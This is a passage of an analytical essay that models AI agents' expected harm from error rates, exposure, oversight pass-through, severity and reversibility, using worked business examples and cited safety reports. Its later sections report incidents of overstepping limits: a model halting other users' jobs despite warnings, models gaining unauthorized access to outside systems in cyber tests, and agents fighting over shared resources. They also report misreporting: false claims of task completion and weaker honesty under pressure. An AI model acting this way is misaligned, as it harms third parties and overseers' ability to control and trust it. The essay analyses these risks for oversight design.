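
On this scale, exposure accounts for 41% of the increase, pass-through for 27% and the loss per error for 32%.

The last ratio combines severity and reversibility, whose effects are harder to separate because the repair cost doesn't depend on severity. Lower reversibility increases the average loss more than higher severity does, whichever changes first. If severity changes first, it multiplies the average loss by 1.7, and reversibility then multiplies it by 3.5. If reversibility changes first, it multiplies the loss by 3.1, and severity then multiplies it by 1.9.

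The increase in dollars is harder to divide among the factors, because each factor's share depends on the order in which they change. If exposure rises tenfold while everything else stays at its advisory value, expected harm rises from $272 to $2,720, an increase of $2,448. If exposure rises tenfold after the other factors have changed, expected harm rises from $7,416 to $74,160, an increase of $66,744. The second increase is larger because each additional payment then carries about 27 times as much expected harm.

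Banks have this problem when they explain why a forecast of loan losses was wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates it with a sales forecast of $32, from 16 units at $2 each. Actual sales are $10, from 10 units at $1 each. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume, so which error looks bigger depends on the order of correction.

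Mei and Lin recommend calculating each factor's effect for every order in which the factors can change, then averaging the results. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The wholesaler's three factors can change in six orders.

| Factor | Increase if it changes first | Increase if it changes last | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $2,448 | $66,744 | $27,372 |
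| Pass-through | $952 | $57,680 | $22,092 |
| Loss per effective error | $1,376 | $61,920 | $24,424 |

The averages add up to the full increase of $73,888. Exposure accounts for 37% of it by this method and 41% on the log scale, so even methods that don't depend on the order can give different results. The figures in the first column add up to only $4,776. The other 94% of the increase comes from the factors multiplying one another.

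An average is useful for describing what happened, but not for deciding what to do next. A wholesaler that already uses the autonomous system and is thinking of going back to 1,000 payments should look at the $66,744 it would save. One that still uses the advisory system and wants to handle more invoices should look at the $2,448.

### What it would take to cancel the increase

If the wholesaler wanted to keep expected harm at $272 by improving only the model, the error rate would have to satisfy

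10,000 × p × 0.9 × $412 = $272, so p ≈ 0.000073

That is about 0.007%, or one wrong payment in 13,600. Confirming such a low rate would take about 41,000 independent trials without an error, using the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. The wholesaler's agent would need four months to make that many payments.

The next table shows the effect each factor could have on its own. In the third column, one factor is set back to its advisory value and the others stay at their autonomous values.

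| Factor | Autonomous value | Harm at the advisory value | Value needed for $272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2% | $74,160 (no change) | 0.007% |
| Exposure | 10,000 | $7,416 | About 37 payments |
| Pass-through | 0.9 | $16,480 | 0.0033 |
| Reversibility | 0.6 | $21,240 | None; $3,600 if staff undo every error |
| Severity | $1,000 | $38,160 | None; repairs alone cost $2,160 |

Halving the error rate to 1% would leave expected harm at $37,080, slightly below what halving severity would leave. Restoring a check as good as the clerk's would reduce harm much more, and it might be easier than making the model 273 times as accurate. Reversibility alone can't cancel the increase, because 180 repairs at $20 each cost more than the advisory system's total harm.

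Combining improvements is more realistic. If a better check stopped 90% of errors and staff undid 95% of the rest, expected harm would be 20 × $69 = $1,380 a month. That is about five times the advisory total for ten times as many payments, so harm per payment would be about half what it was under the clerk.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) claim in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users give up more control to an agent. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, a program only displays the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths in a program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond the limits its developers set. They call only this fifth level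 fully autonomous.

To compare the levels, they collected claims about agents from sources such as research, product marketing and industry surveys, sorted them under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each value. They concluded that greater autonomy increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. They expected it to increase both risks and benefits for efficiency and assistance to users. They found no clear benefit in full autonomy and thought semi-autonomous systems offered a better balance of risks and benefits.

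This argument describes how harm could increase but includes no measured harm rates. Most of the mechanisms fit the formula. An agent with more freedom can take more actions and access more systems, with fewer people checking what it does. But a company can often change each of these separately. If the wholesaler had removed the clerk's approval and changed nothing else, expected harm would have risen from $272 to $1,224. The rest of the increase, a factor of about 61, came from higher volume, larger invoices and slower detection. The wholesaler could have limited all three and still let the model pay without approval.

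Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a strong reason to keep people in charge of decisions that could do catastrophic and irreversible harm. It is a weaker argument for having a clerk approve invoices, especially if she sees only the information that the model used, because the people in 1980 had other warning systems to check.

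The case against full autonomy also depends on what the term means. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses it for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that pays invoices within fixed limits doesn't meet either definition, so a company could accept both papers' conclusions and still automate its payments.

One reply to the broader claim is that a person may be a worse safeguard than software. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. The alternative to an automated check may also be no check at all, since Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Anthropic's automated check missed 12% of Apollo Research's attacks at first, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened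 it. These were artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses, so the 7% isn't an estimate of how often it would miss dangerous commands in ordinary work.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom had previously opposed full autonomy, argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skills that supervision requires. They propose improving human review rather than removing it. For example, a clerk could record her own decision before seeing the model's, and someone who benefits from a payment shouldn't approve it. They recommend combining several such methods but don't test how many errors the combination would stop. It also remains unclear whether good review would be practical for thousands of actions.

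Humans also make errors, and Waymo's driverless cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than its benchmark for human drivers. The difference was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes by the end of June 2026 compared with an expected 404, and smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with 169. This is the company's own comparison, and Quartz (2026) reported that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Within those conditions, though, it is good evidence that removing the human can reduce harm. A driverless taxi replaces a human driver on the same kind of trip, so errors needn't become more severe or harder to reverse, the way they did for the wholesaler.

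The third reply is that an increase in harm may be worth its cost. Srivastava and Sah propose choosing the level of automation with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of automation + cost of oversight + expected loss

In their model, the best level of automation falls as failures become more common or more severe. They assume that more automation always lets more failures through, which isn't true when a good automated check replaces a tired person. The formula also leaves out the value of any extra work that automation makes possible.

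The wholesaler's two systems should be compared on the same number of payments. If the clerk and her colleagues reviewed all 10,000 payments as well as she reviewed the first 1,000, and the other factors stayed at their advisory values, the advisory system's expected harm would be $2,720. The autonomous system does $71,440 more harm, or $7.14 per payment. At $40 an hour, a staff review would cost more than that if it took over 11 minutes. The clerk is therefore cheaper if a review takes only a quick glance at an invoice, but the autonomous system, even with its poor software check, is cheaper if each review requires a long investigation.

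### When removing a reviewer lowers expected harm

Whether automation lowers expected harm depends on how good the reviewer is, what replaces her and what else changes. The table gives the expected harm per 1,000 payments, again assuming a 2% error rate. The miss rates for the tired clerk and the strong automated check come from Anthropic's experiment. That experiment tested checks on dangerous computer commands, so the rates only illustrate what might happen with invoices.

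| Check | q | Harm with advisory S and u | Harm with autonomous S and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 0.2 | $272 | $1,648 |
| Tired clerk | 0.864 | $1,175 | $7,119 |
| Simple software check | 0.9 | $1,224 | $7,416 |
| Strong automated check | 0.11 | $150 | $906 |

If severity and reversibility stay the same, replacing even the careful clerk with the strong check lowers expected harm from $272 to $150. If the wholesaler also lets the model pay larger invoices and notices errors later, expected harm rises to $906, which is more than with the careful clerk under the old conditions but less than with the tired one. To match the careful clerk's $272 under the new conditions, the check would have to stop 96.7% of errors.

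In each of these cases, one check replaces another. Removing a reviewer without replacing her lowers harm only if she introduces more errors than she stops. The careful clerk stops 16 of the 20 wrong payments in 1,000. Assuming that her errors cost as much as the model's, the wholesaler would do better without her if she also made more than 16 of the 980 correct payments (about 1.6%) wrong. If the model's error rate were 0.2%, she would stop only 1.6 errors on average, so making two correct payments wrong would be enough for her review to do net harm.

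A company can review some of an AI system's actions without reviewing them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes human involvement as important where wrong decisions can do significant harm, as in healthcare or policing, but often impractical because decisions come too quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable.

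Suppose 500 of the wholesaler's 10,000 payments are large, and an effective error in one of them costs $5,000 on average. The average for the other 9,500 is then about $171. Large payments account for $45,000 of the $74,160 in expected harm. If the clerk reviews only the large payments, which are 5% of the total number, and stops 80% of the errors in them, the expected harm from them falls to $10,000 and the overall expected harm falls by 47%, to $39,160.

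### Advice that people act on

Advice can do as much harm as action if enough people follow it. The wholesaler's advisory system does 27.2 cents of expected harm per recommendation, so it would do $74,160 of expected harm a month if it made about 273,000 recommendations. A public chatbot can give advice on that scale, and its users may check the advice less carefully than the clerk did.

For advice, the pass-through probability is the chance that someone acts on a wrong recommendation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the first group reported following the model's advice, compared with about 60% of the control group. More than 60%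 reported following even the advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, based partly on how irreversible the advised action was.

These figures suggest that q could be well above the clerk's 0.2, but they don't measure it, because participants reported their own behavior and nearly all the advice they received was safe. The researchers' filter blocked potentially harmful messages, which made up 0.09% of the total. Without it, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. Nobody knows how many of the 22 would have followed such advice. People may be more careful when advice looks wrong. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from AI when the justification was bad. That protection is weaker when wrong advice comes with convincing reasons.

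If people followed harmful advice as often as other advice, ten million similar conversations without a filter would lead about 72,000 people to act on potentially harmful advice (10 million × 0.0096 × 0.75). This calculation doesn't account for severity, and many of those people might suffer little or no damage.

Some people already use AI advice in place of a professional's. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 14% said it had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider. The survey's published estimate is that 14 million adults skipped a visit for this reason, but its other figures imply no more than about 9 million, because only a quarter of adults had ever used AI for health information.

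Skipping a visit can be the right decision, since some visits are unnecessary and cost money. But if one in 1,000 of those 9 million decisions were a serious mistake (an invented rate), the mistakes would affect 9,000 people. Distrust doesn't reliably stop people from acting. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information, and 11% said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

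A doctor could catch some of these errors, but many users never ask one. The health research organization KFF found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health and 58% of those who asked about their mental health didn't follow up with a professional. Some of them may have ignored the advice or asked a trivial question. The others used the advice without anyone with medical training checking it, and the chatbot's provider may never learn about any errors.

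## What happens when the factors depend on one another

The wholesaler could have changed its exposure, checks and severity one at a time. In other cases, one factor tends to be high where another is high, or changing one changes another. Estimating each factor separately and multiplying the results then gives the wrong total.

### The covariance term

Suppose all of an agent's errors take effect and nobody undoes them, so the expected loss per action is the error rate times the severity. One action in 100 is difficult and expensive, such as moving a customer's whole database, and the rest are routine.

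| | Routine actions | Difficult actions | Average over all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | 99% | 1% | |
| Error rate | 1% | 20% | 1.19% |
| Loss per error | $10 | $100,000 | $1,009.90 |
| Expected loss per action | $0.10 | $20,000 | $200.10 |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average loss gives about $12 per action. The true figure is about $200, because the agent's error rate is highest on the actions where a mistake loses the most money.

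Statisticians call the difference the covariance of the two factors. With E for an average over all actions,

E[p × S] = E[p] × E[S] + Cov(p, S)

Cov(p, S) = E[(p − E[p]) × (S − E[S])]

To calculate the covariance, the analyst finds how far each action's error rate and severity are above or below average, multiplies the two differences, and averages the products across actions. The covariance is positive when actions with higher error rates also tend to have higher severity. Here it is $188, or 94% of the true total.

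The correlation between factors can also be negative. If staff prepared the difficult actions so carefully that only 0.1% of them went wrong, the agent's true expected harm would be $1.10 per action. Multiplying the averages would give about $10, roughly nine times the true figure.

An analyst can avoid the covariance term by averaging severity over errors instead of over actions. Only one action in 100 is expensive to get wrong, but these actions account for about one error in six, so the average error costs about $16,800. Multiplying that by the error rate of 1.19% gives the correct expected cost per action. The method needs a record of errors that includes the expensive ones, and it becomes inaccurate if the mix of actions changes.

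When several factors are linked, moderate differences in each can make the product of their averages far too low. Suppose 10% of invoices are hard to read. The model gets 10% of the hard invoices wrong and 1% of the easy ones. Reviewers miss half of the errors in hard invoices and a tenth of those in easy ones. A missed error costs $1,000 in a hard invoice and $100 in an easy one. The expected loss is $5.09 per invoice, but multiplying the three averages gives 51 cents, about a tenth of that, even though no factor differs by more than ten times between the two groups.

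Factors can also be linked over time. If the refund shop's volume rises from 1,000 to 5,000 in December and the rushed clerk lets through 90% of errors instead of 50%, the year's expected harm is $4,400. Calculating it from the average monthly volume and the average pass-through probability gives about $3,750.

### Better systems and heavier use

In these examples, the links between factors already exist in the work. Improving the system can also create a link, because people use it differently once they trust it.

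Suppose the shop's vendor cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. If nothing else changes, expected harm falls from $220 to $22 a month. After a few quiet months, though, the shop sends the model three times as many refunds, stops checking them (q rises from 0.5 to 1) and lets it handle larger ones, which raises the average loss per error from $44 to $176:

3,000 × 0.001 × 1 × $176 = $528

The model is ten times as accurate, but total harm is 2.4 times as high. Harm per refund has fallen from 22 cents to 17.6 cents, and the refunds are larger, so the shop may be happy with the result. But if the larger refunds are also harder and push the error rate back up to 0.3%, total harm rises to $1,584 a month and harm per refund is more than double the original 22 cents.

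The condition for an improvement to backfire is simple. Suppose the product of the other factors grows in proportion to (1/p)^k as the error rate falls. Expected harm is then proportional to

p × (1/p)^k = p^(1 − k)

Lowering the error rate reduces total harm when k is below 1 and increases it when k is above 1. In the $528 example, the other factors grew 24-fold while the error rate fell tenfold, so k is about 1.4.

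Nobody seems to have measured k for a real deployment. Automatic approval becomes more common as Claude Code users gain experience, which fits one part of the pattern, but that is a comparison between users, not between better and worse models. Srivastava and Sah assume that the failure rate and the level of automation don't affect each other, so their formula leaves out the link.

### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

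Anthropic described a case of this kind in April 2026. It found, by its own measures, that Claude Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as its developers intended. It also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. She may be more careful than a novice and still put her clients in more danger, because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most dangerous and remote places. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice guide has an accident on one in 1,000 easy climbs. The seasoned guide halves the danger of any climb, but her usual routes are five times as dangerous as the novice's, so she has an accident on one climb in 400.

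Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on bad intentions or misunderstands a request, which raises S. It often uses complex tools in ways the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder and raises q. It can also work productively with more autonomy and more powerful access, which gives users a reason to watch it less closely. That raises q again, and probably N and S too.

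Anthropic's own staff had behaved this way, using Mythos Preview broadly and often with more access and less human interaction than they had given earlier models. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job that no longer produced useful results. The model stopped all similar jobs, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

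Anthropic said it had not known how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them internally. Its automated tests could not easily imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened. A test suite with that gap can give a low average error rate and miss the covariance entirely, because the missing situations are the ones where errors are both more likely and more severe.

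Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers a narrower set of events than the expected-harm formula. It includes actions by the model that could contribute to very large harms later, such as distorting safety research. It excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, such as a wrong refund.

Anthropic separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security, which is close to the formula's p and q. It graded the mitigating factors in words such as "weak" and "moderate" and gave no overall probability, so readers can't tell how much the risk had risen. Anthropic also recognized that the factors might be linked. One concern was that the unusual contexts that set off bad behavior might also be good opportunities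 for high-impact actions, which it expected to be rare but possible.

Anthropic concluded that a much more capable model that behaved about as well as Mythos Preview would probably get a higher risk rating, and that safeguards therefore have to improve faster than before to keep risks low.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the short explanation that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. This accounts for severity but not for the change in how the models are used, which customers control. A client is safer with a seasoned guide than with a novice if the route stays the same. Anthropic similarly urged its customers not to use the model where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse.

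### Ratings of later models

The rating stayed the same for Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and slightly weaker on most alignment measures. Anthropic also released the model to the general public as Fable 5, so it had to consider harm inside other AI developers and governments. The company had already assessed both for an earlier public model and saw no significant increase.

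For Opus 5 in July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes essentially the same rating as for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", and it assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Anthropic kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the same rating for the November model.

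| Model or report | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | June 9 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| Risk Report | August | Low |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | September 1 | Low |
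| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Low |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 9 | Low |

These are the developer's judgements of its own products. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provided an outside check for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from the report itself and called their review relatively lightweight.

Raising a rating because of uncertainty is consistent with an expected-value calculation. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a model misbehaves once in a million tasks and a 10% chance that it does so once in a thousand. The expected rate is about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate the analyst considers more likely.

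The incidents also show that an average rate can differ greatly from the rate in a particular setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, so the overall rate was one in 120 million. But it had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which the model might have had internet access during a cyber test, a rate of one in 47,000.

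The rate was far higher in a single test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the test's intended scope, affecting real people and organizations, in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The tests involved different models, and the counts may use different standards of severity. These differences can hardly explain the gap between 21% and one in 47,000, so the setting must matter a great deal. All of these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the 21% doesn't apply to ordinary use either.

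### When capability reduces harm

Greater capability can also improve the other factors. A model that recognizes an ambiguous request can ask about it, which lowers p if the answer prevents a wrong proposal. A model that notices its own mistake can report or repair it, which raises u. For instance, OpenAI's coding agents became much better at reversing their own work between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5.

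An agent's questions to its user prevent more harm when it can judge which actions are dangerous. Suppose the agent with the $200 expected loss per action asks about 1% of its actions, and the user stops 80% of the errors among those. If the agent chooses the actions at random, the questions save an average of $1.60 per action. If it asks about exactly the difficult ones, they save $160, which is 100 times as much for the same number of interruptions.

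Honest reporting helps for a similar reason, since staff can repair a failure sooner if the agent admits it. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic took some of its other abilities as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A single upgrade can therefore raise both u for ordinary mistakes and q for rarer, worse ones. The total expected harm depends on which effect is larger where the most money is at stake.

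### Copies that fail together

A company that runs 1,000 agents usually runs 1,000 copies of one model, often with the same instructions and tools. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing each day, the expected number of failures is 10 a day, whether the copies fail independently or together. But independent copies would produce about 10 failures nearly every day, while copies that always fail together would produce 1,000 failures on about one day in 100 and none on the other days.

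If every failure costs the same, the expected harm is also the same. It differs if failures make one another worse. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, X. The expected square is

E[X²] = Var(X) + E[X]²

where Var(X) is the variance, which measures how much the number of failures varies from day to day. For n copies with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

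Var(X) = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of 0 means that the copies fail independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together.

| Correlation between copies | Expected failures | Expected square of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect by watching two agents, nearly doubles the expected harm.

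The square is only an illustration, but limited repair capacity can have a similar effect. Suppose staff can undo 20 errors a day at $5 each, and every error they don't reach costs $200. If the copies fail independently, more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500, so the average cost is about $50 a day. If all the copies fail together on one day in 100, that day costs 20 × $5 + 980 × $200 = $196,100, an average of $1,961 a day. Reversibility is nearly 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, although the staff and their tools are the same.

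Shared failures can also reduce expected harm. Suppose 1,000 agents work on one database, each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and a single failure destroys the database. If the agents fail independently, the chance that they destroy it on the first day is over 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1,000). If they fail only together, the chance is 1%.

There is some evidence that copies of a model make the same choices. Anthropic had Mythos Preview try 250 times to exploit flaws in an old version of Firefox, starting from 50 categories of crash. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. These runs were successes, but copies could settle on the same mistake in the same way. Repeated runs of METR's tasks also agreed more often than independent runs would.

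The cause of a shared failure may lie outside the model. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts occurred in tests from one evaluation partner. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Running a different model in the same faulty setup might not have helped.

Copies can also interfere with one another. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5, Anthropic detected at least one "multiagent turf war", in which agents that shared computing resources used aggressive tactics against each other to finish their assigned math problems. A test of a single agent can't produce this failure, so multiplying the error rate measured in that test by the number of agents would leave it out.

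Companies can limit some shared failures by updating copies in stages. Suppose the 1% is the chance that a software update breaks all the copies that receive it. If the company installs each update on 50 copies first and stops if they fail, the expected number of failures drops from 10 to 0.5, and the expected square of that number drops from 10,000 to 25. This works only for faults that appear quickly. A fault that appears only at the end of the tax year would go unnoticed in the trial and reach all 1,000 copies.

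### Errors that different models share

Using models from several companies should reduce shared failures, but by less than if the models' errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

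Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for the agreement expected by chance and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both studies used models that are now old, and answering test questions is different from paying invoices.

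The overlap matters most when one model checks another. Suppose the wholesaler pays an invoice only if two models read the same amount from it, and each model misreads 10% of invoices. If their errors were independent, both would misread 1% of invoices, and if they agreed on a third of those, the wholesaler would pay 0.33% of invoices wrongly. If they both misread 4% of invoices (an invented figure) and agree on 60% of those, it would pay 2.4% wrongly. The pass-through probability for the first model's errors is then 24% instead of 3.3%.

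Developers face the same problem when they use their own models as monitors. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.8 in its main system for reviewing what its models have done internally. A weakness shared by Claude models could cause the monitored model to make an error and the monitor to miss it.
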